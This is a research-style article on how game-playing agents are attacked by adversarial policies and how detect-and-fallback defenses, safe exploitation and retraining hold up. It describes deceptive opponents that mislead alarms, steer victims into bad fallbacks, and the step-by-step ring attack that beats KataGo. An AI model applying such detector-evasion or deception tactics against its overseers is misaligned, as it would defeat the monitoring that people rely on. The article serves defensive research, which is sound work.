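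*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) shows how much an agent can lose when its choice of policy is predictable. The paper studies agents that store one policy for each opponent strategy they know. After every game, such an agent uses its score to update its beliefs about which strategy it is facing, then picks the policy it expects to do best. This procedure both detects the opponent's strategy and decides when to switch policies. Yang and colleagues built an opponent that runs the same calculation from the agent's point of view, predicts which policy the agent will pick, and plays the best response to it.

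In a soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid, the predicting opponent beat the policy-reuse agent in 99.8% of games, while an ordinary policy-reuse agent won about 50% against a copy of itself. Against a simpler opponent that switched at random among fixed strategies, the predictor's extra reasoning made little difference. It won 98.2% of games, compared with 99.4% for ordinary policy reuse. However, the predictor knew both agents' policy libraries and could infer the other agent's score from its own, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The experiment shows that the predictor could predict the other agent's behavior and doesn't show that it misled the agent on purpose, but an attacker that can predict a switch has most of what it needs to cause one.

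### A deceiver that knows about the alarm

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing a complete detect-and-switch agent against an attacker that knows how the agent works. The attacker plans its moves by simulating the victim instead of training, and the games are small. In the main game, a sender and a receiver play 12 rounds. Each round, the sender proposes a split of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, each gets its share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

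The victim is the receiver, which assumes that the sender either makes random offers or is one of two simple bargainers that offer more after a refusal. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the best response to one is to accept every offer. The deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that it is random, and then offering much less. This sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

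Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a two-part alarm. One part uses a file compressor to check whether the offers look typical of each kind of sender, because a sequence with too many repeated offers compresses too well. The other checks whether the receiver's total earnings are in the range expected for that kind. When no known kind fits, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

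The deceiver had all of this information and still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A more demanding deceiver, which required at least half of the money, would play only when the alarm was lenient, which makes sense because a truly random sender gives away half on average. The less demanding one followed the rules until they forced it to make offers that no longer benefited it, then set off the alarm, since by then it lost little by being caught.

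The alarm hurt the receiver in other cases. Strict settings flagged senders that really were random, and the receiver then refused money it could have had for nothing. Against the less demanding deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's earnings to less than half of what it earned without an alarm. No setting was best against all the senders.

The threat works in this game because a refusal leaves the sender with nothing, so the sender has no reason to provoke one until it has little left to gain from the rest of the game. A runner can't threaten a blocker this way, because in a zero-sum game the blocker gains whatever the runner loses by wearing the mask. Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game, in which the victim falls back to the policy with the best guaranteed result, and report similar findings. In that game, the fallback has to deter the attacker by being hard to beat.

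### Teaching the victim the wrong lesson

Game theorists have studied opponents that mislead a learner in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. A leader that doesn't know what the follower wants has to learn it from the responses, so the follower can respond as if it wanted something else. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a follower of one type consistently imitates another, and the leader plays the strategy it prepared for the imitated type. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Birmpas, Gan and colleagues prove that the follower can always compute an optimal or near-optimal pretense in several versions of the learning process.

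A detect-and-fallback agent resembles such a leader. It commits in advance to one policy for opponents that look normal and another for opponents that look like attackers, and the attacker picks whichever appearance gives it the higher payoff.

The damage can cancel out everything the leader gains by learning. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes an earlier result for security games, in which the leader is a defender who decides how to protect several targets. Under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is to act as if the game were zero-sum, which leaves the defender with only what it could have guaranteed without learning anything about the attacker.

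No-regret learning doesn't prevent this. A no-regret algorithm, such as the EXP3 rule that Liu and colleagues used to choose among robust policies, eventually does about as well as the best single choice would have done against the responses it received. But *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's rewards can choose those responses so that the leader settles on the action the follower prefers.

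These results don't carry over directly to a zero-sum game like You Shall Not Pass, where the leader already knows what its opponent wants, so the opponent can't lie about that. The opponent can still mislead the victim about how it will play, which Tuomas Sandholm, one of the two designers of AWESOME, called the "get taught and exploited" problem.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how little an attacker can lose by provoking a switch. Suppose a victim plays at random until its opponent has made the same move five times in a row, then plays the move that beats it until it loses a round. Someone who always plays rock loses every round after the fifth. An attacker can instead play rock five times, switch to scissors to beat the victim's paper, and start again. It breaks even on average over the five rocks because the victim is playing at random, so it gains an average of one point every six rounds.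 If the victim waited for 20 identical moves, the attacker would gain one point every 21 rounds, but the victim would also take four times as long to start exploiting a real beginner.

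## Choose a fallback that limits what the attacker can gain

The rock-paper-scissors victim in the last example loses points only in the rounds when it stops playing at random, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing it back into random play. In other two-player zero-sum games, a maximin policy, which has the best guaranteed payoff against any opponent, has the same property. Using one as the fallback limits what the attacker can gain by forcing the victim into it.

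### What a maximin fallback guarantees

Suppose the alarm comes in state s and the victim uses its fallback until the game ends. Let U(π, α) be the reward the victim can expect from s onward if it plays policy π and the attacker plays policy α. The value V is the most the victim can guarantee itself from s, and a maximin policy F from s achieves it. Three steps then limit the attacker:

1. Because F is a maximin policy, U(F, α) is at least V for every α, including one designed to beat F.
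2. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker expects −U(F, α), which is at most −V.
3. No policy guarantees the victim more than V, and that includes the main policy. If the victim had not switched, an attacker playing a best response would have expected at least −V.

An attacker that can play a best response to the main policy therefore never gains by forcing a switch, but a weaker attacker might. If the main policy wins 60% of games against the weaker attacker, and the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning, triggering the alarm can raise the attacker's chance of winning by up to 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%. The attacker gets the full increase only if it plays the rest of the game perfectly.

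The remaining loss is the damage done before the alarm. In a game that pays out only at the end, the victim's expected loss relative to the value of the game is at most the average fall in V up to the alarm. A runner with a guaranteed 60% chance of winning at the start and 45% when the alarm comes loses at most 15 percentage points. If the runner has already fallen by then, V is close to zero and no fallback helps. A blocker that flails to raise the alarm loses its position, which improves the runner's chances.

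The guarantee holds only if F is a maximin policy from the state where the switch happens. A policy can be optimal from the start of the game and still play badly in positions it would never reach, and the main policy may have led the victim into one of those. The victim also has to keep playing F until the game ends, because returning to the main policy exposes it to another attack.

In a game with hidden information, such as poker, a player's bets before the switch reveal something about its cards, so a strategy that is safe from the first bet may not be safe halfway through a hand. Switching only between hands avoids this. The argument also does not generally hold with more than two players or when their interests are not directly opposed, as *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* points out.

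### A cautious policy can be easy to beat

The masked runner wins 22% of games against a normal blocker, so its worst-case win rate can be no higher than that. The normal runner wins 14% against the adversarial blocker, only eight points less. If a blocker trained against the masked runner held it below 14%, the fallback's worst known win rate would be lower than that of the policy it replaces.

In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated exactly how much various programs lose to a perfect opponent in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They measured losses in milliblinds per game (thousandths of the big blind, a forced bet). A player that always folds risks no chips beyond its forced bets but loses 750. Seven programs from a 2010 competition, all of which bet and raised, lost between 135 and 422.

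A more aggressive strategy can be less exploitable than a more careful one. One strategy in the Polaris poker program came from solving the game as if every win paid 7% more, which makes a player more aggressive. It was exploitable for 227 milliblinds, compared with 235 for the version solved with the true payoffs. Both came from a simplified version of poker, and Johanson, Waugh and colleagues suggest that the higher payoffs may have hidden some of the errors from the simplification.

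### What it costs to exploit a weak opponent

Equilibrium play gives up the extra points that a main policy is meant to win from weak opponents. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper beats the rocks and loses to the scissors. It therefore earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, while choosing uniformly at random averages zero.

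If the opponent then switches to scissors, a victim who always plays paper loses 1 point a round until the alarm. With a detection delay of five rounds, the victim loses 5 points and needs the gains from 20 earlier rounds to offset that loss.

An attacker can do more damage by attacking less obviously. Suppose the betting test from the soccer experiment raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and is designed to detect the exact change in the opponent's play. If the opponent switches to playing only scissors, each round multiplies the stake by four, so the alarm comes after three rounds and the victim loses 3 points. If the opponent instead plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter each, it gains only 0.25 points a round on average, but the alarm takes about 17 rounds and the victim loses about 4.3 points (calculated from the stake's average growth).

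### Risk only what the opponent's mistakes were worth

In game theory, safe opponent exploitation means exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, studied how to do this in repeated zero-sum games. How much the player may risk depends on the match so far.

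The allowance can't include winnings that came from luck. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays the first of two rounds at random and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper. An attacker who knows this plays scissors after losing. The first round averages zero, but a third of the time the player wins it and then loses the second. Over the two rounds, the player loses a third of a point on average, even though it risked only its winnings.

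A safe rule counts expected gains instead:

1. Start the allowance at zero.
2. In each round, play any strategy whose exploitability is no more than the allowance.
3. After seeing the opponent's move, add what that strategy earns against it on average, minus the value of the game.

The allowance can't fall below zero, because a strategy's average loss in a round can't exceed its exploitability. The final allowance equals the player's total expected gain above the value of the game, so that total can't be negative, whatever the opponent did.

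Under this rule, a rock-paper-scissors player never leaves random play, because random play earns zero against every move and so the allowance never grows. The victim that always played paper broke the rule in its first round, when its allowance was still zero. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent that played it one round in ten would give a random player 0.1 points a round. After ten rounds, the rule would let the player either play paper for certain once or shift a tenth of its play to paper in every round from then on.

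### Restricted Nash responses

A player that accepts some risk of being exploited also wants to gain as much as possible in return. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) starts with a model of the opponent and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

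They prove that this response earns the most against the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. Suppose a restricted response has exploitability ε and some other strategy, no more exploitable, did better against the model. The free part of the opponent takes ε from the restricted response and can take no more than that from the other strategy, so the other strategy would do better in the modified game overall. That is impossible, because the restricted response is a best response there.

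In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted response is random play when p is below 2/3, a mixture of 2/3 paper and 1/3 rock when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9. The table compares these strategies with a half-and-half mixture of paper and random play. All figures are calculated.

| Victim's strategy | Gain per round against the rock-heavy opponent | Largest possible loss per round | Earlier rounds needed to pay for a five-round delay |
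|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | 20 |
| Paper in half the rounds, random in the rest | 0.125 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.167 | 0.333 | 10 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | none |

The restricted response keeps two thirds of the gain at one third of the risk. Mixing in random play only scales both down.

The effect was large in poker. A best response to a model of a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against A60, but lost to all seven other programs, by as much as 701. A restricted response won 582 against A60 and never lost more than 45 to any of the others. An approximate equilibrium strategy won 93 against A60. A victim whose main policy is a best response to its practice opponents is vulnerable to other opponents in the same way, and one that used a restricted response might need its detector much less.

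### What AWESOME does when its assumptions fail

AWESOME, Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm that adapts to opponents with fixed strategies and otherwise falls back to an equilibrium, applies none of these limits while it adapts. It divides play into blocks of rounds called epochs and keeps two hypotheses about the opponents, one that they are playing the precomputed equilibrium and the other that they are playing some fixed strategy.

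AWESOME starts with its own equilibrium strategy. After each epoch, it compares how often each player used each action with the equilibrium frequencies. If any frequency is too far off, it rejects the hypothesis that everyone is playing the equilibrium, picks one action at random, and plays only that action for the next epoch. It then switches to another action if that would have done significantly better. From the following epoch on, it also compares each epoch with the one before. If the frequencies have changed too much, it rejects the hypothesis that the players' strategies are stationary, erases its history, and restarts from the equilibrium. The epochs grow longer and the thresholds tighter, because if both were fixed, chance alone would eventually cause a restart.

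The equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but an attacker can exploit the adapting phase. Suppose an attacker in rock-paper-scissors plays only rock for the first epoch. It breaks even, and AWESOME drops the equilibrium hypothesis. AWESOME then repeats one random move for a whole epoch, and the attacker can beat it in every round after the first. The attacker can also predict and beat AWESOME's move in the next epoch. Then AWESOME restarts, and the attacker repeats the cycle. By this calculation from the published steps, the attacker wins nearly two points every three rounds once the thresholds are tight enough to detect the rock-only play.

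Conitzer and Sandholm did not design AWESOME to pass this test, but the example shows that falling back to an equilibrium is not enough if the agent can lose an unlimited amount each time before it falls back.

### Check the strategy instead of trusting the detector

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026, Boning Li and Longbo Huang put a limit on that loss. Their poker agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and changes it only between hands. At set points in the match, it does the following:

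1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and flags an action only when its frequency is clearly outside a margin around the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, the chance of any false flag in the whole match is at most 5%.
2. It builds a model of the opponent from the flagged actions, using the smallest deviation that the evidence supports.
3. It computes a restricted response to that model.
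4. It computes how much the complete new strategy would lose to a perfect opponent, and discards the strategy if the loss exceeds a budget.

The figure from the last step, called a certificate, is the most the opponent can win on average, even if it knows the strategy exactly. This limit holds whether the detector was right, wrong or deliberately misled, because the calculation never uses the model of the opponent. An earlier approach, in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, is safe with high probability because its set of possible opponent strategies probably contains the real one. An attacker can undermine that kind of assurance by changing strategy.

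Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, using a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The agent faced 12 opponents that each deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. It found enough evidence to respond to 1 of them after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. The detector is slow because it needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an action's frequency has risen from 10% to 28%, and 800 hands supply only 40 to 155 observations for each group. Two of the seven responses at 5,000 hands lost about 0.002 chips per hand. Every strategy the agent played stayed within the budget.

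Li and Huang also built an attacker that deviates strongly from equilibrium until the agent adapts, then plays a best response to the agent. With the budget, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this attacker, or about 7 chips over 800 hands. With the same detector but no budget, it lost 1.25 chips per hand, or about 1,000 in total. This tests a detector against an opponent that deliberately misleads it, although Li and Huang wrote the attack themselves rather than training an attacker to find it.

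Safety lowered the agent's winnings. Against 24 opponents, the agent gained 0.209 chips per hand by the end of an 800-hand match, while a perfect best response would have gained 1.169. Another agent with the same detector played a best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but could have lost up to 2.04.

The budget limits the loss in each hand but not over the whole match. At 0.15 chips per hand, an attacker could in principle take 120 chips in 800 hands. The allowance rule for safe exploitation is stricter, because it keeps the total expected result at or above the value of the game. A designer could combine the two by shrinking the per-hand budget as the allowance runs out.

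### Start safe or start strong

Li and Huang's agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it when the evidence supports doing so. A detect-and-fallback victim starts with its strong policy and switches to the fallback when its detector raises an alarm. While there is little evidence about the opponent, Li and Huang's agent misses easy points and the detect-and-fallback victim is open to attack.

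In rock-paper-scissors, a safe start can take many rounds to produce a gain. A betting test that looks only for the rock-heavy opponent needs about 51 rounds to raise the stake to 20, and random play forgoes about 13 points in that time. A test not designed for a specific opponent may need much longer. For the general test by Gauthier and colleagues, the upper bound on average detection time is about 6,650 rounds here. The real time is probably far shorter, but the bound relies on each player's move distribution staying the same in every round, and an attacker can change its play at any time.

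A safe start delays the loss rather than reducing it. An attacker can play rock every round, which loses nothing on average against random play and raises the stake to 20 in eight rounds. Once the victim switches to paper, the attacker can switch to scissors, as it could have done in the first round against a victim that started with paper. Limiting how exploitable the new strategy is, for example by playing paper only two thirds of the time, does reduce the loss.

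In other games, baiting may hurt the attacker, because equilibrium play can gain from the attacker's mistakes. Starting with the fallback also helps if the match ends before the attacker has finished baiting. But the runner's available fallback is so weak against normal blockers that starting with the stronger policy makes more sense, unless attackers are common or someone trains a better fallback.

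### When the fallback is only approximately safe

Nobody can compute an exact maximin policy for a humanoid wrestling match or full-sized Go, so the fallback will be an approximation, such as a neural network, with weaknesses of its own. If a perfect attacker can gain ε more than the game's value from the state where the switch happens, the limit on the attacker's reward rises from −V to −V + ε. The victim's total loss is at most the damage before the alarm plus the average ε.

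Match results are a poor guide to ε. Among the 2010 poker programs that Johanson, Waugh and colleagues examined, top-ranked Rockhopper beat Hyperborean by only 3 milliblinds per game and PULPO by 9. A perfect opponent would win 300 milliblinds per game from Rockhopper, 135 from Hyperborean and 399 from PULPO. A developer who chose a fallback by playing candidates against each other could easily have picked one of the more exploitable ones.

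More computation does not always make a strategy safer either. The usual method at the time was to solve a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical, then play its solution in the real game. Larger simplified games generally gave safer strategies. But when Johanson, Waugh and colleagues tracked two strategies through billions of rounds of solving, their exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the simplified game. A network trained for longer against the same limited set of opponents could plausibly become more exploitable in the same way.

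Those measurements were possible because poker's structure allows shortcuts. An exact calculation for one program took about 76 processor-days, and without the shortcuts it would have taken years even at billions of game states per second. Li and Huang also need games small enough to search completely for their certificates, and they leave approximate certificates for full-scale poker to future work.

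Some researchers have relaxed the definition of safety instead. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate equilibrium strategy. If that payoff is 0.1 below the value of the game, it becomes the new floor, and the player may risk anything it earns above it. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, similarly argue that the usual standard is too strict, because limited computing power leaves even cautious strategies exploitable.

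This is reasonable for poker programs, but it needs a reliable figure for the floor. For a neural network, that figure has to come from trained attackers, and a better attacker could push the victim below it.

The tester should therefore train attackers against the fallback alone, giving them as much training as the main policy's attackers got and starting some of it from states saved after an alarm. If the best of them gains more against the fallback than other attackers gain against the main policy in the same states, the alarm is helping the attacker. A retrained network used as the fallback needs the same check, since new attackers still beat the hardened versions of KataGo.

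## Compare the defense with adversarial retraining on equal terms

A defender who finds a weakness in the victim can retrain the victim instead of guarding it with a detector. Researchers have tested retraining in robot games, poker and Go, usually by training new attackers against the retrained victim, and in most of these tests a new attacker won. A detect-and-fallback agent must be tested the same way. The results depend heavily on the attacker's starting point, its computing budget and how long the victim computes before each move, so a fair comparison must hold all three equal.

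### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained one runner in You Shall Not Pass against only the adversarial blocker, and another against either the adversarial or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. The adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10% against both runners. However, the runner retrained only against the adversarial blocker lost the ability to get past a normal one. The runner retrained against both lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 48% before retraining.

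Against an attacker that doesn't adapt, a good detector does better than this. The mixed-practice runner gains about 77 points against the attacker and loses 9 against the normal blocker, so retraining pays off only if attackers make up more than about 10% of opponents. The break-even share for a perfect detector with false alarms in 3% of games was 1.1%. Even a detector that catches only half the attackers beats retraining until attackers make up about 19% of opponents. (These shares are calculated, using the masked runner as the fallback.)

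Retraining looked much worse once the attacker adapted. New blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original adversarial blocker had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner instead of confusing it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining seems to protect against attacks that confuse the victim, and they suggest scaling it up with a growing pool of opponents. Go researchers later tried something similar.

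### A rule against passing too early

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and it normally searches ahead before choosing a move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) first attacked the network without search. Their attacker won 99.9% of its games after about 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo.

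The attacker took one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo estimated that it was about 135 points ahead and passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, so KataGo lost by 86 points on average.

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only if its remaining legal moves all lay inside territory that would stay safe even if it passed on every later turn. With this rule, KataGo beat the attacker in all 1,600 games. It also played nearly as well as before, winning 46% of 1,000 games against the version without the rule.

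The rule introduced a new weakness. In a position known as seki, whichever player moves first in a contested area loses stones there. The right choice may be to pass, but the rule forbids it. One attacker, which started its training from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the protected KataGo but lost to the unprotected one. This is close to a forced fallback, because the attacker won by steering the game into positions where the safety measure made the victim play badly. The rule was always active, so the attacker didn't have to trigger an alarm.

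### How the cyclic attack beat the protected KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their main attacker against KataGo with the rule in place. It started against a weak early network that used no search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger network, and later to the strongest network with more and more search. After 2,223 GPU-days, it won all 1,048 games against the protected network without search. It never used the passing trick. A typical win goes like this:

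1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. A detector that relied on the victim's estimate would therefore trigger too late. The network's activations may be more useful. Wang and colleagues compared ring positions with nearly identical positions in which one stone broke the ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of one layer, but they didn't build a detector from this.

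In Go, a fallback has to be very strong as well as resistant to the ring attack. Amateur players beat this attacker easily, but if the fallback only played like a competent amateur, the attacker could force the switch and then win with strong, ordinary Go. This would take almost no effort, because anyone can download KataGo.

### What more search can do

Before each move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. With one visit, KataGo plays the move its network ranks highest. It starts to play better than any human at around 64 to 128 visits. Computing time per move grows roughly in proportion to the number of visits.

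Extra search weakened the cyclic attack but did not stop it. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the protected KataGo and 97% against the unprotected version. Against the unprotected version, its win rate fell to 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. These two rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be about 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

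The attacker used only 600 visits, but its search had an advantage because it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. An attacker must be able to run the victim's network to do this, but doesn't need to see the weights.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones.

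*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests attacks on later KataGo networks. One new attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Another won 65% at 4,096 visits with a new version of the ring. The researchers disclosed these attacks, and in February 2024 the developer added positions from both to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the two attackers' win rates had fallen to 0% and 3%. A further 293 GPU-days of training then produced an attacker that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

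The table combines results from both studies. The column for extra training doesn't include the training of the earlier attacker that each new attacker started from.

| Victim | Attacker's total compute, as a share of the victim's | Extra training for this attack (GPU-days) | Attacker wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker wins with the most search tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, not retrained | 10% | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
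| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds of retraining, last attacker in the series | 26% | 1,005 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Same victim, newly trained attacker | 5% | 1,237 | 4% | none at 8,192 |

The introduction to the 2024 study gives a more dramatic example, in which an attacker's win rate recovered from 0% to 92% with 8% of the compute used for the defense. But it doesn't give the number of visits, and the win rate depends so much on visits that the table is a better guide.

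The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which the researchers did not attack. The results therefore can't show how well a 2026 version would resist attack. But by May 2024 KataGo had been retraining against ring positions for more than a year, and the attack on the last network tested needed the least extra training of all.

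### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The developer's retraining used a small share of attack positions, partly to preserve normal play. The 2024 study also tried a more thorough method, starting from the June 2022 network. The researchers retrained the victim against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the new victim, and repeated this nine times. The victim played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

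In each round, the victim soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. Retraining the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The researchers conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

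After nine rounds of retraining, the victim still lost 42% of games to the last attacker in the series at 65,536 visits, although this was a clear improvement over its original weakness. A new attacker that had never played the earlier versions of the victim won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Both attackers used variations on the ring. A person who could stop one variation could almost certainly stop them all, but the network had to learn each one almost separately.

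The retrained victim also lost some strength in normal play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original network beat it in 66% of games.

The weakness also appeared in a Go program built on a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently from KataGo's convolutional network. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. A fallback network with a different architecture may therefore share the main policy's blind spot if it learns by the same kind of self-play.

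### What the compute shares leave out

Training the new attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, or 21% of the 6,615 used to harden the nine-round victim. The hardening figure includes the compute for the attackers the victim trained against. The new attacker's share falls to 5% when measured against the victim's full 28,296 GPU-days, but 21,681 of those went into ordinary training of the network that hardening started from.

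The same correction makes KataGo's own retraining look better. Between December 2022 and May 2024, KataGo received about 18,400 GPU-days of training. If 0.3% of its games started from attack positions, training on those games took roughly 55 GPU-days, while the last attack took 293, plus 3,378 for its starting point. The defense therefore used far less compute than the attack. The KataGo results show that light retraining fails, and the nine-round experiment is better evidence about heavy retraining. There the defender used nearly five times as much compute as the new attacker, which still won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096.

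### Retraining methods with guarantees

Retraining the victim and the attacker in turn has a basic problem, which is that the two can chase each other without getting anywhere. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that leans toward rock teaches the attacker to play paper, which teaches the victim to play scissors, and so on. Liu and colleagues, whose partially controlled attackers appeared in the evasion tests, address this by making the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the simplest version of their method:

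1. The attacker trains until it plays a best response to the current victim.
2. The victim takes one small learning step against that attacker.
3. The two steps repeat, and one of the victims from along the way, drawn at random, becomes the final policy.

The victim never gets far enough ahead to specialize against an outdated attacker. Finding a full best response every time takes a lot of computation, so a second version trains both players at once and gives the attacker a much higher learning rate.

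Liu and colleagues prove that the average exploitability of the victims produced during training comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible. With full best responses, the number of rounds grows as 1/δ². In the version that uses less compute, the attacker's learning rate shrinks in proportion to δ⁴ and the victim's in proportion to δ⁸. Halving δ makes the victim's learning rate 256 times smaller, which would make training very slow in practice.

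The proof also requires conditions that robot games and Go don't meet. The policies have to be tables with a separate entry for every action in every state, rather than neural networks, and no state can come up in play vastly more often than it comes up as a starting state. A wrestling match has infinitely many states and starts from a narrow range of them. Because the method optimizes the worst-case result, the guarantee doesn't limit how much the victim loses against normal opponents.

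The experiments are still encouraging. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the version with full best responses reached the lowest exploitability and varied the least. In RoboSumo, Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished victim, giving them 100%, 70% or 30% control of the opponent. The attackers scored lower against the victim from the two-speed method than against victims from ordinary self-play, practice against past opponents, or retraining at equal speeds. This is the best result for retraining in any of these studies, and it comes from the right kind of test, although a better attack method might narrow the gap.

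PATROL, the retraining method that Peng and colleagues attacked with neutral units in StarCraft II, also has a guarantee. It aims for an equilibrium in a two-player game, which limits how much an opponent can gain. Its losses under the neutral-unit attacks don't contradict the guarantee, because those units are a third party that a two-player game doesn't include. In addition, training a neural network only approximates an equilibrium. Such a guarantee covers only the attackers it models, and a detector that watches one opponent has the same limitation.

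### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

A detector looks like the easier thing to build, since it only has to notice an attack and not play well against it. Florian Tramèr argued in 2022 that for image classifiers this is mostly an illusion. Suppose a classifier can either label an image or reject it. It labels normal images correctly, and if an attacker changes an image by no more than a distance ε, it either still gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

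1. Take the possibly altered image and search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
2. Output the label of that image.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. The search would take impossibly long, so this isn't a practical defense. But it shows that if a detector catches every attack, a classifier could resist attacks half as large. If nobody can build such a classifier, there is reason to doubt that the detector does.

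The proof doesn't carry over to games because it relies on a small change to an image leaving the right label unchanged. In a game, the opponent really does move, and the victim's best action changes with it. For example, the runner's mask is a crude version of replacing a suspicious input with a normal one, and it fails against a competent blocker because the runner needs to know the blocker's position.

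A simpler version of the argument does apply to games. The main policy, detector and fallback together make up one policy, which has a single worst-case opponent. If that policy resists every attack, it is a robust player, which retraining has so far failed to produce in Go.

A detector has a real advantage only when robustness requires more of some resource, such as thinking time, rather than a loss of playing strength. The victim can then use the extra resource only after an alarm. KataGo's search is an example, since extra visits make it both stronger and harder to attack.

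### A fair test

A fair test compares at least four agents: the original victim, the retrained victim, the original victim with a detector and fallback, and the fallback alone. The protocol below is meant to avoid favoring either defense.

1. **Give both defenders the same budget.** It should include the cost of any attackers the defender trains for practice. A defender who doesn't retrain the main policy can spend the money on a better fallback.
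2. **Give every attacker the same compute.** Count it in GPU-days and not in training steps, because games against a victim that searches more cost more to play. Report the cost with and without earlier attackers. The last attack on KataGo cost 3,671 GPU-days in total but only 293 beyond its starting point.
3. **Give every attacker the same access.** If the attacker on the retrained victim can run the victim's network, the attacker on the defended agent should be able to run the main network, the fallback and the detector.
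4. **Use several starting points.** These should include random weights, the best attacker against the original victim and the best attacker against the other defense, plus a strong normal opponent.
5. **Train for evasion and for forced fallbacks,** and report the best attacker of each kind.
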